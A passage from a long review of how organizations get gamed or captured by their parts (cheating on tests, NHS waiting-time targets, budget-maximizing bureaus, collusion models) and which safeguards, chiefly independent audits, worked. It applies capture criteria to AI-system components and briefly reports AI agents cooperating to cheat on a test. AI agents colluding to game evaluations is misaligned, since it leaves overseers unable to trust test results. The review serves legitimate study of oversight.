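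Cheating also increased when the scores began to matter more. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils who failed to meet minimum scores. In classes well below average, each policy raised the rate of suspected cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. Classes well above average, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change. Low personal stakes are not much protection against gaming. The threat to Chicago's teachers was fairly mild, since the city didn't close and restaff any elementary school on probation in those years. The job-training awards were also modest, averaging 7% of a centre's budget, and staff seem to have received little of the money as bonuses.

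In England, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. A third of them had "corrected" some of their response times, and the records showed a spike at eight minutes where there should have been a steady decline. Nine hospital organizations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, although some of these adjustments were honest mistakes. Auditors spot-checked 41 organizations and found deliberate misreporting at three.

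These rates are hard to compare, because the investigators looked for different things and nobody audited the English figures systematically. Bevan and Hood suspect that the government preferred not to look. They also suggest that gaming spreads because honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage when their neighbours report better numbers. This is plausible, but the inquiries were too scattered to show how many managers started gaming for this reason.

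### Did the targets work anyway?

A policy can produce this gaming and still do more good than harm. Official figures show that 23% of emergency patients in England spent more than four hours in the department in 2002, and only 5.3% did by the spring of 2004. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had adopted star ratings.

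Surveys of emergency patients are one check on how much of the improvement was real. In 2004/05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Patients may have misremembered or counted from a different moment. Still, the survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients, who had no star rating to protect, also reported an improvement, of eight percentage points.

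Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared waits for planned treatment in England with those in Scotland, which had the same kind of health system but didn't adopt the policy. If waits fell more in England than in Scotland after 2001, they could attribute the difference to the targets, as long as nothing else that affected waits had changed in only one country. The Office of Health Economics (OHE, 2016) reports the result as an improvement of about six or seven percentage points in the share of patients waiting more than six months.

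Hospitals could have produced some of that by editing their lists or by making short waits longer. Bevan and Hood warn that a maximum wait gives hospitals an incentive to let their better results slip towards the limit. But Propper and Sutton, in *Do Waiting time targets work?*, report that shorter waits fell as well, although the policy didn't focus on them. A hospital that was only moving patients around the limit would have had no reason to shorten those waits. The government also kept tightening the limit, which left hospitals less room to settle just below it. According to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, the maximum wait fell from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008.

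OHE reports that a follow-up study found no loss of quality as measured by deaths or readmissions. This is reassuring about the most serious kinds of harm, but those measures would have missed the eye patients, since going blind because of a cancelled appointment doesn't count as a death or a readmission.

The strongest evidence in favour of a target comes from emergency departments. From 2004 hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a share that the government later lowered to 95%. *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that managers could lose their jobs over poor results. Under that pressure, doctors might have cut treatment short or admitted people to wards just to meet the deadline.

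In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used a method called bunching to measure the target's effects. Far more patients leave just before the four-hour mark than we would expect without the target. Researchers can estimate how departures would otherwise have been spread, and compare affected patients' outcomes with those they would have had without the target. They found that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department, and that doctors treated them more intensively and admitted more of them. Mortality fell by 14%.

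Bevan and Hood list the same cluster of departures around four hours among the signs of gaming. Both readings could be partly right, because a cluster appears whether doctors hurry or clerks alter the times. But altering the times can't lower the death rate, so if the estimate is sound, many patients did get faster care.

It is less clear why fewer patients died. Doctors shortened waits and gave extra treatment at the same time, so either change could have saved lives. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients and found that mortality fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, but not in those whose admissions rose most. They therefore think the shorter waits were responsible, though in their summary on VoxEU, an economics website, they acknowledge that this comparison is not causal. Admitting patients is expensive, so if the extra admissions saved nobody, the target also wasted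 money. Even so, they judged the policy a cost-effective way to reduce deaths.

### When does a measure do more good than harm?

The same government set waiting-time targets for the eye hospital and the emergency departments. The eye hospital's target led to patients losing their sight, while the emergency target seems to have saved lives. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula may explain the difference, because its result depends on what the extra effort displaces. In the eye hospital, two groups of patients competed for the same appointments, and the target covered only one of them. The emergency target covered almost everyone who came in, so a department couldn't meet it by ignoring half its patients. Treatment also became more intensive, even though the target didn't measure it.

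It also helps if the measure is part of the purpose and not only a sign of it. A long wait in an emergency department can itself harm a patient, so a department that actually shortens the wait has done some good whatever its motives. A test score is only evidence of learning, and a teacher can raise it without the child learning more. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) raises the related possibility that targets work where people largely agree that performance has to improve. English waits had been notoriously long for decades, and few doctors would have defended them.

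An otherwise sound measure can also fail just because the people being judged control the records. Chicago schools collected their own pupils' answer sheets and tidied up the pencil marks before sending them in, and ambulance services logged their own response times. This problem is easier to solve than finding a better measure of what children learn, and remedies such as outside auditing address it directly.

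A measure can also get worse with use. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes a cycle in the job-training programme. The federal agency set a measure, local managers learned to game it, the agency found out and revised the measure, and the managers sometimes learned to game the new one too. A study of a target's first few years may therefore overstate how well the target works.

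The case for a measure is good when it captures something that matters in itself, leaves out little that competes for the same effort, and relies on records that the people being judged don't control. The four-hour target met the first two conditions fairly well and the third rather badly. Its figures couldn't show whether it was worth having, because a hospital that treats patients faster and one that falsifies its recorded times can both report 96%. The evidence had to come from results that didn't count toward the hospitals' star ratings, such as whether patients survived.

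## How do departments come to steer the organization they serve?

A Chicago teacher who changed her pupils' answers got a better score for her class, but the school system still decided what its schools were for. In capture, by contrast, a part changes what the whole organization does. To do that, a department needs a concern of its own and some power over people outside it. Sociologists and economists have usually studied one or the other, so few of their cases establish both.

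### Seeing the company from one department

James March and Herbert Simon explained in *Organizations* (1958) how a department can develop its own concern without anyone intending it. Nobody can attend to everything a large company does, so the company divides its goal into sub-goals and gives each to a unit. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, point out that this leaves each person with fewer things to keep track of. But people in the sales department then spend their days on sales, receive reports about sales, and hear their colleagues talk mostly about sales. They also tend to notice facts that fit what they already believe and explain away the rest. After a few years they may come to see selling as the company's goal, a shift known as sub-goal identification.

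Simon saw benefits as well as drawbacks in people identifying with a group. *Simon on Social Identification* (Koumakhov, 2016) explains that, in his account, people who do so can more easily coordinate their expectations and their interpretations of events, and organizations need this coordination to hold together. However, members of the group also start to think and behave alike.

DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested the idea in 1958 on 23 middle managers from one manufacturing company attending a training course. Each read a case study of about 10,000 words on a steel company and wrote down the most important problem facing it. Dearborn and Simon asked them to think as a new company president would, not as members of a department. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives named the company's organization, compared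 with four of the other 18. Only three people named human relations, and they worked in public relations, industrial relations and the medical department.

If an executive's department made no difference, the sales executives would still have stood out this much about 3.5% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not strong. Three of the five outsiders who named sales were accountants, which Dearborn and Simon explained by noting that their work on product profitability brought them into contact with sales. That may be right, but after seeing the answers, one can find a way to reconcile almost any result with the hypothesis. A more basic difficulty is that the executives had to choose one problem, and a sales manager who puts sales first may still see the others perfectly well.

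James Walsh returned to the question in 1988, in *Selectivity and selective perception*. He recorded managers' whole work histories, gave them a loosely defined decision to make, and used three measures of how they handled the information. The managers did not turn out to be "simple-minded information processors". Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, then repeated both studies and concluded that the results had differed because the procedures did. Managers saw a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to identify more. Beyer and colleagues found mostly negative links between experience and perception, so experience seemed to make managers miss some problems more than it drew their attention to others, which they called selective imperception.

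Other results are just as mixed. Stimpert and Duhaime (2008), in *How Influential is Experience?*, found no association between top managers' careers and their beliefs about how to run a diversified firm. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional Background as A Determinant of Executives' Selective Perception*, found that executives' backgrounds affected which changes they saw in the firm's effectiveness, but not which changes they saw in its environment. If that holds up, this bias is worrying, because people who judge success by their own department's standard may not notice that the company is failing by another. Several of these studies, though, looked at where executives had worked in the past, and an executive who has left sales may well leave its outlook behind. March and Simon's argument is mainly about the reports and colleagues around executives now.

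Time pressure also seems to narrow managers' focus. In *Managing with Style?*, Lo, Brahm and colleagues (2021) studied 126 department managers at a Japanese retailer and sales managers at a Chilean drinks company. All of them split their attention between two equally important kinds of work. Under heavy time stress they favoured the work they knew best, but with time to spare they favoured the work they knew less well. In Chile, managers with more experience of beer sold relatively more beer than soft drinks only in the hot months, when demand peaked. Lo and colleagues argue that favouring familiar work under pressure is sensible, because a little attention to an unfamiliar task may achieve nothing. They tested expertise, not loyalty to a department, but their result suggests that some narrowness comes from overload and would go away if the overload did.

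Executives do sometimes see the company from their own department's point of view, but the habit looks weaker and easier to interrupt than the 1958 test implied. The habit also changes nothing by itself, because the other departments can still outvote a sales department that thinks only of sales.

### Control of what others depend on

When Crozier studied the French state tobacco monopoly in the 1950s, he found that others in its plants couldn't easily overrule the maintenance men. Rules specified nearly every task, and seniority decided who got which job, so supervisors had little power to reward or punish workers. But the rules couldn't determine when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take, and only the maintenance men could fix the machines. Production workers depended on them, and supervisors didn't know enough to check their work. They guarded this position by keeping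 their knowledge unwritten and objecting strongly when operators tinkered with their own machines.

Crozier concluded in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* that when nearly everything in an organization is predictable, people who control a remaining source of uncertainty have power over everyone it affects. The fewer such sources there are, the more power each one gives. Management can therefore give its experts more power by adding rules, as long as the rules can't cover the experts' own work. The plants' lower supervisors, who had no control over the maintenance men, mostly gave up. They rarely held strong opinions and took no pride in their work.

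Crozier also doubted that a group's devotion to its own task is always sincere. A group that presents its partial objective as an end in itself can claim to be the most crucial part of the organization, which helps it bargain. He thought this worked where groups were isolated from one another and a member's prospects depended on his group's success. Where people advance by joining other groups and showing that they understand larger goals, the same devotion holds them back. March and Simon's salesman really believes that the company exists to sell. Crozier's bargainer may only find it useful to say so, and an outsider would have trouble telling the two apart because they say the same things.

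The maintenance men had real power, but it is less clear that they steered the plants. They won independence and privileges, while the monopoly went on making tobacco products. Crozier acknowledged that his model rested on French data, and he thought a French dislike of face-to-face dependence helped keep the system going.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik came closer to measuring what such power can do in a 1974 study of 29 departments at the University of Illinois. They asked department heads which departments had influence and counted each department's seats on important committees. Powerful departments received a larger share of the budget, even after Pfeffer and Salancik allowed for teaching load, national ranking and number of staff. Their budgets also followed student demand less closely over the years. In a companion article, the two researchers traced departmental power mainly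 to outside grants, which brought in money the whole university needed.

The influence could run the other way, since a large budget can make a department powerful, and colleagues may rate a department as powerful because they can see it is rich. But that doesn't easily explain why powerful departments' budgets responded less to enrolment. A university may have good reasons to protect a research department that few students choose. If it wants to put its teachers where its students are, though, the powerful departments seem to have pulled it away from that aim.

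### Do departments grow for their own sake?

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen assumed that senior officials in any department try to enlarge its budget, because pay, reputation and power tend to increase with it. The legislature knows how much it values the department's services but not what they cost, and it has no other supplier. So the department can offer a fixed amount of service for a fixed budget, which the legislature can only accept or refuse.

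Suppose Q units of service are worth 100Q − Q² to the legislature and cost 60Q to produce. The first unit is worth nearly 100, and each further unit is worth about 2 less than the one before. The best output is the point at which a little more service is worth exactly what it costs:

100 − 2Q = 60, so Q = 20

At 20 units the service is worth 1,600 and costs 1,200, which leaves a surplus of 400. But a bureau that wants the largest possible budget will expand for as long as the legislature will pay enough to cover its costs. It stops where the total value equals the total cost:

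100Q − Q² = 60Q, so Q = 40

The legislature now pays 2,400 for a service worth 2,400. It is no better off than it would be without the bureau, because each of the last 20 units cost more than it was worth.

The bureau in this example produces too much but doesn't waste anything. If each unit cost 40 instead of 60, it would also waste money. The best output would then be 30, but the bureau would expand to 50, where the total value peaks at 2,500. Fifty units would cost only 2,000, so the officials would have to spend the other 500 on something else.

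The prediction changes if officials care about the money left over after paying for the service, which they can spend on extra staff or comforts. The economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger suggested this in 1974, and Niskanen later accepted it. In the first example, that amount is at most 40Q − Q², which is greatest at 20 units. The bureau then produces exactly the right amount but charges 1,600 for work that costs 1,200. Someone who checked only for excess output would miss the overcharge.

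The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy made a more basic objection in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). Much of a department's budget may be grants it passes on to other bodies, and a larger grant does little for the official who approves it. Winning a larger budget takes effort, and much of the benefit goes to junior staff, who have the least say. Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather do interesting policy work in a small office close to the minister, and that they will give up routine work, and the money attached to it, to do so. He called this bureau-shaping. From 1988 the British government moved most of its civil servants into separate agencies. If Niskanen was right, senior officials should have fought this hard. They didn't, but ministers had ordered the change, so their cooperation is only weak evidence that they wanted it.

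André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected tests of Niskanen's model in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), and the results considerably weakened it. Officials usually ask for more money, but they often get less than they ask for, and the growth of a bureau's budget seems to do little for its officials' careers. Their requests don't establish self-interest as the motive either, because an official who believes that her service matters more than any other will also ask for more money, as March and Simon would have expected.

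### Allies outside the organization

A department can also gain influence by speaking for outsiders the organization needs. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes a case. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, control floods, generate power and develop a poor region. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions, so they gave the farm programme to the agricultural colleges' extension services. The services had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. Harcourt Morgan, the director responsible for agriculture, had been president of the University of Tennessee, and the TVA's own agricultural staff shared the colleges' outlook.

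The results went well beyond farming. At first, the TVA bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs to protect them and keep the shore public. The agricultural staff opposed public ownership, and the TVA switched to buying as little land as it could. It also sided with the colleges against other federal agencies that wanted to work with farmers in the valley, including the Soil Conservation Service. Selznick called the underlying process co-optation, in which an organization brings possible opponents into its decisions to reduce the threat they pose. *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* describes how the process can reinforce itself. As staff specialize, they become narrower and more conscious of their own group, while outside interests come to favour the same policies as they do. The organization responds to the resulting trouble with still more specialization.

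Selznick had access to the TVA's staff and files, so he could follow a change of policy and identify who had argued for it. But the TVA's leaders may have thought the concessions to farm groups were worth making. Private power companies wanted to stop the agency from selling electricity, and the farm groups had allies in Congress. If the leaders knowingly gave up the shoreline to save the power programme, they were still steering the agency. Selznick replied that the concessions had consequences nobody had expected, since the agricultural staff went on to shape policies that had little to do with protecting the power programme.

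George Stigler offered a more general theory in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries usually get the regulation they want because they have more at stake than anyone else. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers a dollar each and gives ten firms a million dollars each. Each firm has good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly any customer would bother to write a letter. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board hadn't admitted a new major airline since 1938. He also examined American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits to hold back a competitor, while farmers wanted high ones. The limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

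The truck limits fit Stigler's theory, but a correlation across states can't show what the railroads did or whether it worked. The theory also had trouble explaining why Congress largely deregulated airlines and trucking between 1978 and 1980, over the objections of many companies that the old rules had protected.

### Agreements that management cannot see

The departments discussed so far had something that the rest of the organization needed. Workers without that advantage can still make a management policy fail if they agree among themselves. In 1931 and 1932, researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works, near Chicago, watched 14 men wire, solder and inspect telephone equipment. The company paid the men by the piece as a group, so working faster should have earned them more. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson reported in *Management and the Worker* (1939) that the men had their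 own idea of a proper day's work. They called a man who did much more a "rate-buster" and one who did much less a "chiseler", and might punch either on the arm. They also helped one another, swapped jobs and reported a steady output every day.

Fear may explain much of this. It was the Depression, and the men thought that if they worked faster the company would cut the piece rate or lay some of them off. Roethlisberger and Dickson gave this little weight and explained the output by the group's social life, although a shortage of work ended their study in 1932. Either way, the bonus failed because of an informal agreement among the men.

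Garicano (2026), in *OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization*, uses the wiring room to argue that an employer can get every individual's incentives right and still fail, because members of a group can do one another favours that the employer never sees, such as clocking out for a colleague who left early.

Jean Tirole's 1986 article "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies" models an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker knows whether his job is easy or hard, and he gains if the owner mistakes an easy job for a hard one. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how hard the job is. He can hide that proof but can't forge it.

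Suppose a worker with an easy job saves effort worth 10 by passing it off as hard. If the supervisor finds proof, the worker will offer him up to 10 to keep quiet. A supervisor on a flat salary gains by accepting, and the owner learns nothing. The owner can outbid the worker by paying the supervisor 10 for each such report, but the reward then uses up everything she saves by learning the truth. She gains only if secret favours are worth less to the supervisor than what the worker gives up to provide them. If the worker gives up 10 to provide a favour worth only 6 to the supervisor, a reward of just over 6 will get her the report, and she keeps nearly 4. She can also order less work on hard jobs, which leaves the worker less to gain from pretending, but then less gets done when a job really is hard.

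The supervisor and the worker have no authority over the owner, but together they decide what she believes, and she bases her decisions on it. Tirole offered a theory of such deals between supervisors and workers but did not estimate how common they are. In Garicano's version, the practical question is whether any group could reach a deal that its members would prefer to following the rules. Economists call an arrangement collusion-proof if it leaves no such deal. Garicano, whose article is about AI agents that cooperated to cheat on a test, thinks this standard may be too demanding for organizations of people.

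### Leaders whom nobody can remove

An organization's leadership can also be the part that captures it. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that this had happened to Germany's Social Democrats. He chose a party that believed in democracy because, if leaders escaped their members' control there, they would probably do so anywhere.

Michels thought officials came to control the party because it was so large. Hundreds of thousands of party members can't negotiate, run newspapers or manage funds, so they appoint full-time officials to do it. The officials become skilled at the work, while most members are too busy to follow it closely. The officials also control the party's press and money, which makes it hard for a challenger to become known. Many officials had once been manual workers and didn't want to go back. Their income and standing now depended on the party's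 survival, so they grew cautious about anything that might lead the government to suppress it, including the revolution it was supposed to bring about. Michels concluded that a few people end up ruling every large organization, which he called the iron law of oligarchy.

In August 1914 the party's members of parliament voted to fund the war, after years of resolutions against war. Some leaders feared for the organization if they refused, and many readers have taken the vote as confirmation of the iron law. But a great many ordinary members also supported the war, so the vote doesn't show that leaders overruled them. The law also has at least one exception, a large American printers' union that had real competition for its leadership for decades. The mechanism is still convincing, because each step requires only that people are short of time and want to keep their jobs.

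### What would prove capture?

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that scholars diagnose capture too easily. A rule that pleases an industry may also be good for the public, or the industry may have been lucky. They asked anyone who alleges capture to start with a defensible account of the public interest, and then to show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry acted to cause that shift, and that its actions could plausibly have been enough to do so.

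Stigler's evidence on truck weight limits falls well short of this. He showed that the limits suited the railroads in some states and the farmers in others, but he didn't show which limits would have been best for the public or how anyone obtained them. Selznick's evidence on reservoir land comes much closer, because he could compare an earlier policy with a later one and name the people who pressed for the change.

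Carpenter and Moss were writing about industries and their regulators. For a component of a larger system, whether the component is an office or part of an AI system, the standard becomes:

- The system has a known purpose, which observers can state before they look at the outcome.
- The system's behaviour shifted away from that purpose and toward the component's own objective.
- Something that the component did caused the shift.

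This version leaves out intention because March and Simon's salesmen could turn a whole company toward sales while believing they served it well, and a piece of software's intentions may be even harder to establish. But without intention, the second condition is easy to abuse. Almost any change in a system suits one of its parts, so an observer who infers a part's objective from the change will find capture almost everywhere. Evidence for the objective has to come from elsewhere, such as what the department's staff are paid to do or how a component behaves in other tasks.

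Ideally, a researcher would establish the cause by comparing the system with an otherwise identical one in which the part is missing or has a different objective. Pfeffer and Salancik couldn't remove a powerful department from the University of Illinois to see where its money would go.

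## Which safeguards worked in human organizations?

Some safeguards are easier to test because a government can choose by lottery which places get them. If places randomly chosen to get more auditors do better than the others, the auditors are probably the reason. Economists have run several experiments of this kind since the early 2000s, so the evidence on some safeguards is better than the evidence on the failures they address. The evidence is strongest for independent audit, with two randomized field experiments and a national audit lottery supporting it. One randomized experiment favours giving officials more discretion. The evidence for moving staff between posts comes from a study of one bank and some laboratory games, and the evidence for rival centres of power comes from a single trade union.

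Most of these studies measured theft, waste or false reports. They therefore test safeguards against agents whose interests conflict with the principal's more directly than they test remedies for goal displacement, which often involves no dishonesty. If Blau was right that insecure officials cling to rules, fear of an auditor might even make a clerk more rigid.

### Auditors whom the factory cannot dismiss

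Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chooses its auditor and pays the fee. To prevent cheating, an audit firm can serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw the certificate of an auditor who files false reports. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

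In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change how about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, were audited. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

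The old system produced almost no useful information. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants kept particles in boiler smoke within the legal limit, and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineering colleges measured the same smoke and found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, the plants' own auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80%.

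Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them. This is good evidence that the false reports came more from the terms of the job than from the auditors' character.

The plants with assigned auditors also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's behavior, since it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore seem to have changed conduct mainly where plants expected someone to act on them.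 The size of the reduction is less certain, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had reasons to think the readings were genuine.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Higher fees alone probably would not have, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the higher fee without reporting more accurately. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at around $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and the benefit at $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on rough assumptions about the damage pollution does, so it is less reliable than the measurements. The researchers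 also warn that the results might weaken over time if the colleges' staff began to collude with the auditors, which would repeat Tirole's problem of the bribed supervisor one level higher.

### What an auditor can find

A national programme in Indonesia gave villages about $8,800 each to build small public works, most often a gravel road. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java that were about to build such a road. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

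Olken measured theft by sending engineers to dig samples out of the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent, allowing for normal losses, which he had measured by building test roads. In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of the money was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Estimates of the difference range from about 5 to 9 percentage points, and most are close to 8, but in some versions of the analysis the difference is only just distinguishable from chance.

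The threat of an audit alone seems to have reduced theft. Theft was no higher in villages that the auditors visited only after the road was finished than in villages that they also visited during construction. An audit cost $335 and prevented about $468 of theft. Olken estimated a net gain of about $245 per village after including the longer life of the road, the cost of raising taxes and the villagers' time.

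He also found that in villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. About 30% of all households got such work. The auditors examined the accounts and the construction site but didn't check who was related to whom. The relatives may have been more reliable workers, but Olken thought it somewhat more likely that officials had switched to a kind of favour that nobody was auditing. That would be the opposite of how Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker responds to measurement, which is to shift effort toward the measured task.

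Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, because the auditors mostly found faults that would embarrass an official but not convict him. They reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but mostly with procedure. Half the villages kept their expenditure ledger incorrectly, and 38% hadn't followed the tendering rules. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to fear from a public reading of the findings, and Olken's estimates suggest that only about 6% went missing in their villages.

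Olken also tried having villagers do the monitoring. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40%. Theft of wages fell substantially, but wages were only about a fifth of the spending, and the total amount missing changed little. Olken argues that a labourer at the meeting would fight for his own pay, whereas the missing gravel harmed each villager only a little, so nobody had much reason to contest it.

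In other villages the invitations came with anonymous comment forms. Missing expenditure fell by 5 to 9 percentage points when schools distributed the forms, but didn't fall at all when neighbourhood heads, who were part of the village government, distributed them. The comments returned through the heads were also more favourable, even though more money was missing in those villages. The heads had apparently given the forms to people who would say nice things. The safeguard failed in these villages because the people distributing the forms were close to those it was supposed to check.

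Since 2003, Brazil has used a public lottery to choose which local governments to audit. A team of 10 to 15 federal auditors spends a week or two in each selected municipality, and the programme had completed 2,241 audits by February 2015. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had been audited before. Those with an earlier audit had about 8% fewer corrupt acts. The programme saved about 567,000 reais per municipality per year, out of 15 million in federal transfers, if the money stolen fell in proportion to the number of corrupt acts and the effects on neighbouring towns are included.

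This effect is much smaller than in Java, where the threat of an audit cut theft by nearly a third. But Olken's villages knew an audit was coming, while a Brazilian town had on average only a 1.3% chance of selection in any one lottery, and a past audit didn't raise that chance. Past audits most likely reduced corruption by making mayors take the risk more seriously. An extra audited neighbour reduced a town's corruption by 7.5% if the town had an AM radio station, but had no detectable effect without local media. Audits also made later police or court action about 20% more likely, and Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of such action. The 72% comes from a model of how mayors decide, so it is less certain than the 8%.

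The audits had no measurable effect on ordinary mismanagement, such as badly stored medicine or improperly completed forms. This matters for goal displacement because much of what Merton described would count as poor administration, not theft. The results in Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* are slightly more encouraging, since managerial practices improved for four years after an audit, but only in highly corrupt municipalities. This was the only short-run improvement they found among bureaucrats, although the same audits were effective at removing corrupt politicians from office.

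### Discretion instead of checking

Even if auditors reduce theft, more monitoring can accompany worse performance. "Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery" (2018), by Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger, used independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria and interviews with managers in the government organizations responsible for them. A one-standard-deviation increase in officials' autonomy was associated with an 18% higher project completion rate, while the same increase in reliance on incentives and monitoring was associated with a 14% lower rate.

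These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. An organization that keeps failing to finish its dams will probably attract more supervision, and ministers may leave a successful one alone. The negative result for incentives does fit the multitask model, under which weak incentives are better where much of the work is hard to measure. But Rasul and Rogger's index combines incentives with monitoring, so it can't show that inspection by itself does harm.

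"The Allocation of Authority in Organizations" (2021), by Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, reports a randomized experiment on discretion in Punjab, Pakistan. About 600 officials in 26 districts bought everyday supplies, such as paper, for government offices. A separate accounting office had to approve each purchase before the government would pay, and it could keep asking for more documents almost indefinitely. The researchers gave some officials more petty cash, which they could spend without prior approval, and a fixed list of the documents that the accounting office could demand. They offered others a bonus for good performance.

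Officials with more autonomy paid 9% less for goods of the same quality. A skim or kickback would normally raise the price, so if autonomy led to more of this kind of corruption, the savings must have outweighed it. (We can't tell from prices whether officials bought things the office didn't need.) The bonus had little effect on average. Autonomy helped most where the accounting office tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonus worked only where the accounting office didn't do this, because officials can't respond to an incentive to buy cheaply if somebody else decides when they can buy.

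More checking helped in Java, but less checking helped in Punjab. One difference is that Punjab's accounting office could veto a purchase beforehand, which gave it power over people who needed its signature, rather like Crozier's maintenance men. An auditor in Java or Gujarat could report on a road or a chimney but couldn't stop anyone from working. The two groups of studies also measured different outcomes, and a study that measures only theft will count an honest office as a success even if it finishes nothing.

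The Brazilian audits may have had this effect. In "Is Corruption Good for Your Health?", Guilherme Lichand, Marcos Lopes and Marcelo Medeiros found that the programme reduced corruption in health spending, but that towns also spent much less, and hospital beds and immunization coverage got worse. Officials may have stopped buying because they could no longer profit from it, or because they feared an auditor would treat an honest mistake as a crime. Suppose a town spends 100 on health and officials steal 20, leaving 80 for patients. If a crackdown frightens officials into spending only 60, of which they steal 6, theft falls by 70% but patients receive only 54.

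This evidence is weaker than a direct comparison of randomly chosen towns, and it seems to conflict with Olken's finding that audited villages got better roads for their money. But towns in Brazil could refuse to spend, while the villages in Java had little chance to, because they had already received their grants and chosen their projects when they heard about the audits.

The most plausible reading is that inspecting results afterward does more good than approving paperwork in advance. This is a guess from comparing very different settings, because none of these experiments varied only the timing of a check. The results may instead differ because the settings had different main problems. Olken's villages were losing a quarter of their money, whereas in many Punjabi offices the monitors were slowing things down.

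### Moving people to new posts

A large multinational bank in Argentina recommended that a loan officer stay with the same business customer for no more than three years. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated every month how likely the firm was to repay, from 1 (safest) to 5. These duties conflicted because a bad rating could make the officer's earlier lending look foolish.

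In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) followed 100 loan officers and 1,248 firms. During an officer's first two years with a firm, her ratings became more favorable and less informative. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, once the researchers controlled for other banks' ratings of the same firms. In the third year, as reassignment approached, the ratings became much more informative. Firms rated 2 at the end of that year were 28 percentage points more likely to default than those rated 1.

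The bank didn't assign rotation at random, but the three-year limit depended on the calendar rather than on how the customer was doing. Ratings that a computer program calculated from the firms' accounts showed no three-year pattern, so the firms themselves weren't changing on that cycle. Officers who ended up keeping their customers also became more candid in the third year, so expecting a successor was enough to make them more candid.

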